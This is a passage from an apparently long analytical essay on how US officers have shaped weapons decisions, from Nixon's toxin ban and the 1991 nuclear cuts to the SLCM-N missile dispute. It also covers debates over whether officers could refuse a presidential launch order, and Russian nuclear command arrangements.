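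Two others wanted to give up toxins altogether. Gerard Smith, who had warned against the Taiwan war plan in 1958, now ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He wrote in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the case for retaliating with toxins was unpersuasive when the country already had lethal chemicals, and that the political damage would be far too great. Meselson (1970) told Kissinger in *What Policy for Toxins?* that the United States "would lose nothing of important value" by treating toxins as biological weapons. In February 1970 Nixon gave up all toxins, however they were made, and this time the chiefs got nothing in return.

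The Pentagon planned to halve its budget for biological research, to about $10 million a year, and to hand its laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and the Pine Bluff plant to the health department. In 1975 a Senate committee investigated a small store of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, that the CIA had kept in spite of the ban.

Nixon's decision also made a treaty easier. Britain had proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and Nixon supported the proposal's aims in his order. The United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It forbids countries from developing, making or stockpiling the weapons but allows defensive research, and it has no inspection system.

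The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat to develop new weapons in secret, through a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), found that part of the pressure for this work came from a civilian, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering had military uses. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

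Vannoy was therefore right that nobody could verify a ban, and right to worry about a Soviet arsenal that the United States could not match. But this does not mean Nixon should have kept the weapons. The Soviet Union had a biological programme before 1969, while the United States still had one, so American weapons had not deterred it from making its own. The main argument for giving up the weapons also did not depend on Soviet restraint. The council's staff had judged them nearly useless even for responding to a biological attack, and the United States still had its nuclear arsenal.

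The Soviet programme counts against relying on a treaty without inspections. Wampler points out that Soviet officials suspected the Americans of cheating too. They had some grounds, because the CIA had kept a hidden stock and the American defensive programme still allowed some offensive research. Each government could believe the worst because neither could check. The renunciation did little to restrain the Soviet programme, the largest in the world, but it probably still lowered the danger. It closed an American production line for agents that might have escaped or been stolen, and it removed an example that poorer countries might have copied.

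### Colin Powell's proposal and the 1991 withdrawal

General Colin Powell became chairman of the Joint Chiefs in October 1989. As a young officer in West Germany he had guarded an atomic cannon, and he had come to doubt that an army could use such weapons sensibly. In his memoir, *My American Journey* (1995), he recalls asking the Joint Staff to study short-range nuclear weapons. The staff recommended getting rid of nuclear artillery shells because they were troublesome to keep and expensive to modernise, and because accurate conventional weapons could now perform many of the same tasks.

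The army disliked the idea, since nuclear shells gave its artillery prestige, and the other service chiefs took the army's side. Powell, the country's most senior officer, wanted fewer nuclear weapons and took the study to Defence Secretary Dick Cheney anyway. Cheney's civilian policy staff, led by Paul Wolfowitz, wanted to keep the weapons, and Cheney told Powell that none of the civilian advisers supported him.

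One civilian, Bush's national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, already agreed with Powell on a related question. He had argued since the mid-1980s for a ban on ship-launched nuclear cruise missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*.

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, but it left American officials unsure who would control Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. On 5 September Bush asked his advisers for bold new ideas on arms control. Cheney dropped his opposition, and Powell's study was ready. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, a small group put the plan together in about three weeks and left the State Department out until the last moment.

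Bush announced the plan on 27 September. It went well beyond artillery shells:

- The army would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 warheads for Lance missiles.
- The navy would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, including the nuclear version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. About 500 weapons were normally at sea.
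- Long-range bombers would come off alert, and so would missiles that the latest arms treaty had already marked for retirement.

Bush acted alone and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. A treaty would have been too slow. The START treaty on long-range weapons, which he and Gorbachev had signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate, and the Soviet short-range warheads were small, portable and scattered across republics that were about to become independent. The American ones had also lost most of their purpose, because the Warsaw Pact no longer existed and the Lance missiles and artillery shells in western Germany could hit only targets in Germany or just beyond it.

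Gorbachev answered on 5 October. He promised to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, to take tactical weapons off ships and submarines, and to stop nuclear tests for a year. According to Sokov and Potter, Soviet leaders had much the same reasons as the Americans, above all the fear of losing control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Boris Yeltsin made further promises for Russia in January 1992. By May, Russian forces had moved the tactical warheads out of the other former Soviet republics.

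*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest numerical cut in so short a time. The cuts also made it less likely that an officer would start a nuclear war on his own. Under the advance permission that Eisenhower introduced, this had been most likely to happen on a collapsing front in Europe, and after 1991 the American army had no nuclear weapons to fire there.

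The drawback of acting so quickly was that neither government gave the other any right to inspect. Russia still has many more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States, and American officials have accused it of failing to keep all of its promises. Negotiating a treaty might have settled the numbers better, but thousands of warheads would have stayed in place while the Soviet Union fell apart.

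Powell's military reasons for the cuts did not prevail until Bush wanted a large gesture quickly. As chairman, Powell was willing to support cuts before Moscow had agreed to match them. Obama later sought a chairman willing to do the same but never got one.

### The cruise missile that Biden could not cancel

Bush had ordered the nuclear Tomahawk off the navy's vessels, but according to Sokov and Potter, officials insisted on keeping a large share of its warheads in storage. The government did not decide to retire them until 2010. In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed a successor, known as SLCM-N.

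In 2022 Biden's Nuclear Posture Review proposed cancelling the new cruise missile. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the review called it "no longer necessary" because some submarines already carried a ballistic missile with a low-yield warhead, the W76-2. The navy's budget request said the cruise missile was too expensive and would arrive too late to meet the need.

Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, and several officers said publicly that they wanted the missile. Admiral Charles Richard, the head of Strategic Command, wrote to legislators on 4 April that the war and China's nuclear growth had convinced him that "a deterrence and assurance gap exists". The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon officials disagree with Biden proposal to shelve Trump-era sea nuclear missile* quotes him as saying that a low-yield, non-ballistic weapon that needed no visible preparation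 would fill the gap.

Richard's wording alluded to drawbacks of the alternatives. An enemy can see crews loading nuclear bombs onto aircraft, while a submarine can carry a cruise missile unnoticed. And an enemy that detects a ballistic missile launched from the sea cannot tell whether it carries one small warhead or several large ones. But a nuclear cruise missile would also be hard to identify, because it would look much like the conventional ones that the navy fires in ordinary wars.

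General Tod Wolters, who commanded American forces in Europe, had already agreed with Richard when a House subcommittee asked him. On 5 April General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the House Armed Services Committee that he still supported the missile. He said that "this president or any president deserves to have multiple options", the Arms Control Association reported. According to Breaking Defense, he denied that the White House had ignored officers' advice and said that he had many chances to make his views known.

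Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin, a retired general, defended the cancellation on the same day, saying the missile's "marginal capability" was "far outweighed by the cost" (Marine Corps Times, *US Strategic Command chief sea missile cancellation opens deterrence and assurance gap*, 2022). Serving officers were divided over the missile. Admiral Michael Gilday, the head of the navy, told a House hearing that spring that he was not yet convinced it justified so large an investment.

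Testimony from officers who wanted the missile helped its supporters in Congress. After Milley testified, Mike Rogers, the House committee's senior Republican, said, "That's all we needed," according to *Political brawl looms over nuclear cruise missile Biden plans to scrap*. Angus King, an independent who chaired the Senate subcommittee on nuclear forces and usually voted with the Democrats, said Richard's evidence inclined him to continue at least the research, according to Defense News' *US nuclear commander backs sea-launched cruise missile Biden would cancel* (2022).

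Democrats controlled both chambers, but in June the Senate committee approved $25 million for the missile and the House committee $45 million, both tiny sums for a weapon. Jim Cooper, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee, said the money would "keep the program warm" in case the military later wanted to build the missile (Washington Times, 2022).

Biden tried to cancel the missile, but Congress had made it a legal requirement by the time he left office. ExchangeMonitor (2025) reported that Congress repeatedly declined requests from Biden's officials to end the programme. The defence act for 2024 required the executive branch to bring the missile into service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025). The next year's act required the navy to set up a separate programme for it.

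President Trump's return to office settled whether the missile would be built, but not how to pay for it. For 2026 his administration put all the missile's funding into a one-off budget bill, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Administration Increases Nuclear Weapons Budget* (2025). Congress then used the 2026 defence act to speed up the work more than the administration had asked, as the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains.

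The request for 2027 again contained nothing for the missile. Brandon Williams, who runs the agency that builds American warheads, said in April that the one-off money was keeping the work going and that the missile's warhead, the W80-5, was ahead of schedule. He expected to ask for more in 2028, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Williams* (2026). Deb Fischer, a Republican senator from Nebraska, warns in ExchangeMonitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process* (2026) that the funding gap could make the navy miss Congress's 2032 deadline.

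Army Recognition (2026) describes plans to put the missile on a future class of battleship as well as on submarines. American surface ships would then carry nuclear cruise missiles for the first time since Bush removed them.

### Did the officers overstep in 2022?

Congress raises and pays for the armed forces, so officers answer to two sets of civilians who may disagree. The law lets the chiefs take recommendations to Congress. The Senate also asks nominees for senior commands to promise to give committees their personal views on request, even if those views differ from the administration's. Milley had backed the missile during his confirmation in 2019. Asking for his view in 2022 would have served no purpose if he had changed it merely because the president had changed.

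Biden's White House accepted this in principle. In September 2021 senior officers testified that they had favoured keeping some troops in Afghanistan, which Biden had decided against. His press secretary, Jen Psaki, replied that he wanted candour, not "yes" men and women, but that the decision was his, as reported in The Hill's *Overnight Defense & National Security*. Afghanistan was an easier case for a president, though, because Biden could withdraw the troops whatever the officers said.

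President Eisenhower, who had been a general for much longer than he was a politician, called the chiefs' right to go to Congress "legalized insubordination". He asked Congress to repeal it in 1958, but Congress refused. If a president rejects the officers' advice, the same officers can help his opponents defeat him.

Some of what happened in 2022 supports Eisenhower. James Inhofe, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, complained to Defense News that the administration "continues to ignore their best military advice", as though the advice settled the matter. No senator questioned Richard's reasoning when he made his case to a Senate subcommittee, according to the Cipher Brief opinion article *U.S. Strategy for Addressing the Nuclear Deterrence and Assurance Gap*. Milley's argument also needed questioning. Every new weapon gives a president another option, so his reasoning would justify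 buying any of them, and the president he served had decided he did not want this one.

Richard went further than Milley and Wolters. They gave their views in answer to questions, while he put his in a letter the day before a budget hearing. The law requires commanders to tell Congress which of their priorities the budget leaves unfunded. Richard wrote that his command's priorities were adequately met and asked for no money, but he added the passage about the gap, which he could have kept for the hearing. That was closer to lobbying, although he did it openly and under his own name.

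Still, Congress, not the officers, reversed Biden's decision, and many of its members would have wanted the missile without any encouragement. They have kept pressing for it under Trump, when they have no quarrel between the president and his commanders to exploit. The testimony probably mattered most in the first year, when the programme needed Democratic votes to survive and King was undecided.

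Biden was also in a weaker legal position than Nixon or Bush. They gave up weapons the country already had, which a president can order the forces to withdraw without a vote, and both announced their decisions within weeks. Biden was giving up a missile that did not yet exist and had to do it through a budget that Congress writes, so any officer who disagreed with him was bound to be asked about it in public.

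On balance, the officers were entitled to testify as they did and Congress to disagree with the president, but legislators made a mistake by treating the testimony as decisive. Austin's objection was about cost, and Richard was not well placed to answer it because Strategic Command does not buy the missiles in its plans. The navy, whose own chief had doubts, would have to pay for this missile and find room for it on its submarines.

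## Whether officers can stop a president's launch order

No officer has a formal veto over a nuclear launch, but a president cannot launch alone, because officers have to transmit the order and others have to carry it out. An officer who disagreed with the order might have only a few minutes to object, whereas officers who disagreed with President Biden about a missile had months to make their case to Congress. Officers' chance of stopping a bad order depends on how it reaches them and on what the law lets them refuse.

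### From warning to launch

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, spent decades studying how a launch order would travel. His *Loose cannons* (2020) gives approximate times for a scenario in which Russia attacks with land-based missiles, which take about half an hour to arrive, and the president decides to respond before they land.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens | What officers do |
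|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Satellites detect the missiles. Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in the threat. | They must act. If they report no confidence, the process stops. |
| 4 to 9 | Officers alert the president and call senior advisers into a conference. | They must act. |
| 9 to 10 | A duty officer in the Pentagon war room describes the threat, the options and the likely deaths, and recommends a response. | They advise. |
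| 10 to 17 | Ground radars confirm the attack. The president decides, after consulting anyone or no one. | They advise if asked. Nobody has a veto. |
| 17 to 18 | The president names an option. The war room checks the president's identity with a code. | They must act, but they check only who is speaking. |
| 18 to 20 | The war room sends a short coded order to the crews. | They must act. Nobody has a veto. |
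| 20 to 27 | Crews check the order's codes, unlock the silo missiles and fire them. Submarines start firing at about minute 35. | They must act. Nobody has a veto. |

The officer who briefs the president may be a one-star general or a colonel, and has about a minute to do it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the vice president, the defence secretary and several others join the conference if they reach a telephone in time, but sometimes they don't. Blair writes that they only listen unless the president asks for their views.

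The president has a code that proves identity, but the military holds the codes that make a launch order valid. It kept them even after President Clinton, by Blair's account, ended pre-delegation of launch authority in about 1993. Officers can therefore physically block a launch, but their formal task is only to confirm that the order is genuine.

Officers can most easily stop the process leading to a launch order before the president hears of it, by deciding that a warning is false. Even then, the procedure discourages hesitation. Blair writes that in the two most frightening false alarms, American warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alarm instead of the permitted three, and their superiors fired them immediately.

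A president could also order an attack when no missile is on its way. Peter Feaver distinguishes between officers waking the president and the president waking the officers. He thinks that when the president wakes the officers, the president would need help from many people, who would ask what was going on. Blair is less confident. He writes that if the president chose an existing plan that used forces already on alert, carrying it out would take only a few minutes.

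Accounts also differ over whether the order must pass through the defence secretary. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official under President Obama, told senators in 2017 that it would go from the president to the secretary and then to the head of Strategic Command. Blair says the war room sends it directly to the crews and Strategic Command at the same time. The law allows a president to depart from the usual chain of command in this way. Wellerstein sides with Blair and cites William Perry, a former defence secretary, who confirmed that a determined president could bypass the secretary.

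If Blair is right, the most senior officers can object only when the president consults them first or someone in the war room hesitates. A general who learned of the order at the same time as the launch crews would have to persuade the crews to ignore a valid message.

### Schlesinger's reported instruction, 1974

In the summer of 1974, the Watergate scandal was about to end Richard Nixon's presidency, and people around him worried about his drinking and state of mind. Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out any nuclear order from the president.

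The evidence for Schlesinger's instruction is thin. He described it years later, and no written version is known. Blair mentions it in a single sentence, which implies that Schlesinger gave it before October 1973, months before the date usually given. Nobody knows which officers heard it or whether they would have complied.

As defence secretary, Schlesinger was in the chain of command, but he had no authority to overrule Nixon. He was asking officers to delay a genuine order from the only person entitled to give one. The delay could have saved millions of lives if Nixon had lost his judgement, but it could also have left the country unable to respond in time to a real attack.

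Blair was a young officer in Montana in October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war. One night Kissinger, Schlesinger, the White House chief of staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs put American forces on worldwide alert. Nixon was asleep and, by Blair's account, had been drinking. Blair and his crewmate took their launch keys and codes out of the safe and waited for an order to fire. They did not know that the president had taken no part in the decision to raise the alert.

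That year Major Harold Hering, who was training for the same job, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force pulled him from the course and later discharged him. Most people would agree that a launch officer in an underground capsule should not judge the president's sanity, but Wellerstein asks who should do it instead.

### Kehler and Hyten, November 2017

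In 2017 President Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and on 14 November the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on presidential launch authority. Neither chamber's foreign affairs committee had examined the subject since 1976. Senator Chris Murphy said at the hearing that members feared the president was unstable enough to order a strike wildly at odds with the national interest (hearing record, Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019).

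General Robert Kehler, a retired head of Strategic Command, testified that even a president's nuclear order had to satisfy the laws of war. Under those laws, an attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. When Senator Ben Cardin asked whether he would have disobeyed a president who ordered a disproportionate first strike, Kehler said yes.

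Senator Ron Johnson asked about an order that had skipped the usual consultation. Kehler replied he would have said, "I have a question about this," and, "I am not ready to proceed." When Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly. McKeon suggested that the president would tell the defence secretary to order the commander to act and, if that failed, would replace one of them. He called this a real constitutional crisis.

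Kehler's other answers showed limits to this check. He said he had never thought a launch order needed approval from the National Security Council. He agreed that a president who judged an attack imminent would have almost absolute authority, and conceded that the early warning signs of such an attack were "not precisely defined". When Senator Todd Young asked what legal test an officer would use to decide whether a strike was proportionate, neither Kehler nor McKeon could name one.

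Four days later General John Hyten, who then held Kehler's old post, told a security conference in Halifax, Canada, that he would refuse an illegal order. He said he would tell the president that the order was illegal, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options, as Insinna reported in *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order* (2017). But Hyten was assuming a president willing to discuss alternatives after a refusal, and the senators were worried about one who wouldn't be.

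### Milley, January 2021

On 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask what would prevent an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. In *Peril* (2021), the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report that Milley then summoned officers from the Pentagon war room. He went over the launch procedure, told them that he was part of it, and had each confirm that they understood. The book compares this to what Schlesinger did.

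Milley gave his own account under oath to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 28 September 2021. He said he had told Pelosi that only the president could order a launch, that the process would prevent an illegal or accidental one, and that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. He then held a short meeting to remind his staff of the procedure, and told the acting defence secretary, Christopher Miller, about Pelosi's call. He denied trying to change the process or insert himself in the chain of command. He said presidential and Pentagon directives included him in the communications so that he could make sure the president was fully informed.

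Critics thought Milley had overstepped his authority. Senator Marco Rubio urged President Biden to dismiss him for undermining Trump as commander in chief. Miller objected instead to Milley's telephone calls to his Chinese counterpart. According to *Peril*, Milley promised in one call to warn his counterpart if the United States was going to attack. Milley testified that he had been trying to calm Chinese fears of an attack that Trump did not intend, and that the defence secretary's staff knew about the calls. Biden kept him in the job.

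In both accounts of the January meeting, Milley told officers he had a part in the procedure. The dispute is over whether he already had one. If the directives required his participation, he was reminding his staff of the rules. But in Blair's description, the chairman joins the conference only if there is time, and the launch order goes out without the chairman's personal involvement. Officers who had learned that version could have thought Milley was telling them to wait for him. Waiting would have delayed a rash order, but also the response to a real attack. The directives are secret, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

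At the same hearing, a senator asked Milley why he had not resigned when Biden rejected his advice on Afghanistan. Milley answered that the country did not want generals "figuring out what orders we are going to accept".

### The limits of the duty to refuse

The modern American rule on illegal orders owes much to the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Lieutenant William Calley argued in his defence that he had been following orders. According to Deccan Herald, a military court ruled that obedience is no excuse if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known that the order was unlawful. Lawyers call such an order manifestly unlawful.

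Defense One (2025) cites a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey in which four out of five service members understood that they had to disobey illegal orders. Recognising an illegal order is harder, particularly for a missile crew. A soldier told to shoot prisoners can see what is wrong, but the crew receives only a message half as long as a tweet, which names an option and a time and gives no reasons. McKeon told the Senate that the system is meant to leave the decision to four-star officers and the defence secretary rather than to a 23-year-old lieutenant. But if Blair is right about the route the order takes, it could reach the lieutenant without any of them approving it.

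Senior officers face a different obstacle because their own lawyers have already approved the plans. Kehler said that legal advisers took part in every step of planning and settled any problems before an option went into what he called the playbook. A commander who refused one of these options would have to argue that the lawyers were wrong or that circumstances had changed. Blair thinks the plans are hard to defend, since they include about 1,500 aiming points, many hundreds of them inside large Russian and Chinese cities. But an officer with minutes to act is unlikely to reopen a question that the lawyers spent months on, so the legal check is weakest for prepared attacks, which are also the ones a president could launch fastest.

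Even if lawyers have approved a plan's targets, the president may lack the authority to start the war. McKeon testified that the president would need a vote in Congress to strike North Korea if no attack was under way or about to happen. Kehler agreed that officers would ask what authority the president had, but Feaver pointed out that they might decide the president's powers as commander in chief were enough. Presidents of both parties have begun military operations without a vote, so an officer would find it hard to call such an order plainly unlawful.

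An order can also be lawful but disastrous. Daniel Maurer, a law professor and retired army officer, argues in a passage quoted in *Another must-read from Dan Maurer* (2024) that an officer has no legal grounds to disobey a lawful order because it is unethical. Refusing might show moral courage, but a court-martial would not accept that as a defence.

A retired general told Blair that he had stood next to President Carter during an exercise in which Carter reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike by ordering a massive one. That order all but guaranteed that the Soviet Union would fire everything it had left. In a real war, officers would have had little reason to refuse it, because Carter was sane, was responding to a nuclear attack, and had presumably chosen from options that planners had given him. Wellerstein thinks that discussions of launch authority focus too much on a president who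 suddenly goes mad, and too little on one who makes a terrible decision in a crisis or follows warlike advisers.

### From restraining generals to restraining presidents

The early arrangements were based on the opposite fear, that officers would be more willing than civilians to use the bomb. Wellerstein borrows the image of the president as a safety catch from the political scientist Paul Bracken, who compared the armed forces to the trigger. Wellerstein suspects that the roles may now have been reversed. American generals now rarely call for treating nuclear weapons as normal weapons, and the witnesses in 2017 reassured the Senate by describing how officers would restrain a president.

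Wellerstein finds relying on a military veto unsatisfactory for two reasons. If officers can veto a launch, civilians no longer fully control nuclear weapons, and civilian control is one of the main arguments for giving the president sole authority. Officers are also so committed to civilian control that they would probably hesitate to refuse an order in all but the most extreme cases. He challenges anyone who relies on a military veto to explain why the country should not write it into the rules. He thinks an improvised veto may be the worst arrangement, since nobody can predict how it would work in a crisis.

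A partial answer to Wellerstein's challenge is that a written veto would let a general block any launch, including a lawful and necessary one, while the existing duty requires officers to refuse only illegal orders. Few people who want officers to refuse illegal orders also want them to share the president's decision. But Wellerstein is right that that duty does not protect the country from a reckless order that is legal.

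Officers may also push a president towards launching. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, who cut the target list in 1991, as saying that the military had built a procedure that "powerfully biased the president's decision process" towards firing before the first enemy warhead landed. People who play the president in exercises still complain that the process rushes them into a decision. Some senators look to military commanders to slow the process down, although the armed forces run it.

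### The argument over officers' legal role in 2026

The practical case for having officers act as a check is that nobody else is in a position to object between an order and a launch, and even a short delay gives a president time to reconsider. This check works only if officers dare to speak. Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026), in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk*, argue that officers must be able to raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation.

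Opponents answer that voters have already chosen who should decide. Rubio told the 2017 hearing that people think about nuclear weapons when they elect a president, and warned against "bunker lawyers" who disobey any order they disagree with. He also feared that allies would doubt American promises and enemies would take more risks. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026), in *Who Checks the President?*, leave it to elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public to check contentious policies. That works well for a war that Congress has time to debate, but not for a launch that could be over in less than half an hour.

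The dispute became more pointed in November 2025, when six Democratic lawmakers released a video urging troops to disobey illegal orders. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked his legal adviser, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, what officers should do if they received an illegal order. Widmar in effect advised them to leave the service, according to Raw Story's *You should simply leave*. The Daily Beast quoted a former senior defence official who disagreed, telling CNN that an officer has every right to say "This is wrong" and should not have to walk away in silence.

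The objection to resigning is especially strong for nuclear weapons. Resigning over a long campaign may at least draw attention to it, but an officer who walks out during a launch decision is replaced without having given the others in the room a reason to stop.

The lawyers who would support a refusal have also become less secure in their jobs. *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department* recounts that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the army and the Air Force soon after taking office and described them as potential "roadblocks" to a president's orders. In July 2026 Widmar announced that he was retiring for personal reasons, nearly a year before the end of his term (Rutledge, 2026, *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*). A commander in Kehler's position would turn first to a legal adviser. If advisers expect to lose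 their jobs for objecting, the check Kehler described weakens even though the law has not changed.

Caine treats "can we do this?" as a question for officers and "should we do this?" as a question for others, a division that Maurer (2026) examined in *Can We Do This?*. This division keeps generals out of policy but still lets them object to an illegal order. However, the worst mistakes in ordering a nuclear launch may be legal. The chiefs told Kennedy in 1962 what they thought he should do about Cuba, and he was free to ignore them. A chairman who thinks an attack would be a catastrophe can likewise tell the president so without claiming a veto.

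In *The Discipline of Refusal*, Shulkitas (2026) points out that officers have a clear rule for plainly unlawful orders but none for lawful orders that seem to damage the constitutional system. As a compromise, he proposes that officers put such concerns in writing to their commander and copy an inspector general, while the commander remains free to go ahead. No one would have time to do this between minute 17 and minute 20 of a launch. It would be more useful in Omaha, where an officer could record doubts about an option years before a president chose it.

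### Adding a second civilian

Senator Tom Udall pointed out at the 2017 hearing that every other step in handling American nuclear weapons needs two people, and he asked why a first strike should not also require the vice president's agreement. Wellerstein describes a proposal by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter under which whoever stood first and second in line to succeed the president would both have to agree. Those two are usually the vice president and the House Speaker. Their plan would let the president decide alone if nobody could reach those two in a crisis.

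Officers in the war room already check a code to confirm the president's identity. If they had to check codes from two or three people, an order with one missing would be invalid, and no general would need to decide whether the president was being reckless, a judgement officers are badly placed to make.

A president can dismiss a defence secretary who says no, but not a vice president. The Speaker is more independent and may belong to the other party, but giving a legislator a role in military command would invite a constitutional challenge. All three witnesses in 2017 were wary of Udall's idea. McKeon doubted that it was wise to dilute the president's authority as commander in chief. He also expected any president to consult the vice president anyway, but that expectation is no safeguard if a president chooses not to.

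The arrangement would also fail if everyone consulted made the same mistake, and Wellerstein warns that small groups are prone to this. It would help most when a president wanted to strike first and had time to consult others. If missiles were already on the way, those others would have to join the conference and decide within the six minutes available to the president.

### Asking the attorney general

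Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose requiring the attorney general to confirm that a launch order is within the president's powers and otherwise lawful. This would ensure that someone makes the legal decision, and that it is a civilian rather than a general. It would also raise the question of whether the president may start the war without Congress, which the military lawyers who clear the targets leave open.

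One weakness of the proposal is that the president appoints and can dismiss the attorney general. Another is that an attack can be legal without being sensible. Wellerstein doubts that legality is the right test, because lawyers can argue indefinitely over the laws of war, which have not stopped the United States from preparing elaborate nuclear plans. A favourable legal opinion might even make things worse, because an officer with doubts would find it harder to refuse.

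### Barring first use without Congress

Some legislators want to take the decision to strike first away from the president. Representative Ron Dellums proposed this in 1972. In 2017 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would have allowed a first nuclear strike only if Congress had declared war and expressly authorised one.

This reform would do the most to help officers, because it would make many reckless orders plainly illegal. A commander unexpectedly ordered to attack North Korea would only have to check whether Congress had voted, rather than weigh proportionality.

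There are serious objections to such bills. Wellerstein thinks they amount to a disguised promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because none of their supporters expects Congress ever to vote for a nuclear attack. Asking for a vote could itself set off a crisis. All three witnesses in 2017 saw value in leaving enemies unsure when the United States would use nuclear weapons. Rubio suggested that this uncertainty may have deterred Saddam Hussein from using chemical or biological weapons in 1991.

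The ban also would not cover every bad decision. The 2017 bill let the president determine whether an enemy had launched a nuclear attack, so a president misled by a false alarm could still have ordered a launch. Wellerstein adds that if a small state fired one missile and it failed in flight, the president could legally respond with far greater force.

Congress would also have to pass a law to limit the president's power to launch. In June 2026 the House voted 215 to 208, and the Senate 50 to 48, to order American troops out of the war with Iran. The war went on because the resolution did not have the force of law (Curlee 2026, *Hold Fast*). A president would probably veto a law limiting the launch power, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

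### Giving everyone more time

Blair wants the United States to give up both striking first and launching on warning, and to rely on forces that could retaliate after an attack. A president would then never have to decide in six minutes, and a false alarm would pass before anyone acted on it. Feaver also told the Senate that the best reforms give the president and the advisers more time.

Waiting is safe only if a president or a successor, and the means of sending an order, survive the attack. Blair estimates that the present command network would probably collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike, although the submarines could last for months. He therefore wants a much sturdier network as part of the same reform. Until the country builds one, the generals who say waiting is too dangerous have a reasonable argument. However, the network's weakness does not justify keeping the option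 of striking first, because a president considering a first strike would not have to hurry because of incoming missiles.

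## Officers' nuclear authority in Russia, Pakistan, India and China

Some American reformers want a second person to approve a president's nuclear order. Russia may already require this, and the second person could be a general. According to *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Slocombe, 2006), only the most senior political leaders may authorise nuclear use in every country where anything is known about the rules. Officers' power still varies widely under this arrangement, depending on whether they hold the warheads and codes and whether the political leader can dismiss them.

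Russia, Pakistan, India and China publish far less about their nuclear command systems than the United States does. Most of what outsiders know comes from foreign researchers, former officials and what occasional crises have revealed.

### Russia's briefcases and General Staff

Russian doctrine, which President Putin last revised in November 2024, leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Three people have a briefcase, called a Cheget, that lets them take part in the decision over a communications network called Kazbek. They are the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, the body of officers that plans operations and directs the armed forces. Each can use the briefcase to confer with the others and send permission to the General Staff, but not to fire a missile directly. Once permission arrives, the General Staff's central command post issues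 the launch order and the codes that unlock the weapons.

Accounts differ over how many of the three must agree to a launch. Wellerstein reports a common belief that at least two must, though outsiders do not know whether the president has to be one of them. Blair's *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, written for an American commission in the late 1990s, implies that permission from any one of them would be enough.

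*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives the most detailed description of Russia's launch procedures. In its account, the president can order retaliation only after the early-warning system has transmitted a "missile attack" signal. A first strike would have no such signal, so officers at the central command post would have to generate one by hand, on the orders of both the president and the defence minister. If this is right, a Russian president, unlike an American one, cannot start a nuclear war alone. Some defence ministers have been career officers and others civilians, such as the economist Andrei Belousov, whom Putin appointed in 2024.

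Blair writes that the General Staff holds both the unlocking and the launch codes, so it could start a missile attack "with or without the permission of political authorities". It could also fire land-based missiles by remote control from its war rooms, without the crews in the field. In the early 1980s, Soviet engineers tested a link that would have saved a few minutes by giving political leaders their own launch button and bypassing the General Staff. The link would have strengthened civilian control but removed the last people able to question a mistaken order.

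Russia's armed services hold the nuclear warheads fitted to missiles, and a directorate of the defence ministry stores the rest, so no civilian agency has custody of any.

Outsiders can be fairly sure about the briefcases because Russian leaders have talked about them. In January 1995, a scientific rocket launched from Norway appeared on Russian radars as a possible attack. All three briefcases went on alert, and President Yeltsin, Defence Minister Pavel Grachev and General Mikhail Kolesnikov, chief of the General Staff, followed the rocket on their screens. The alarm ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*.

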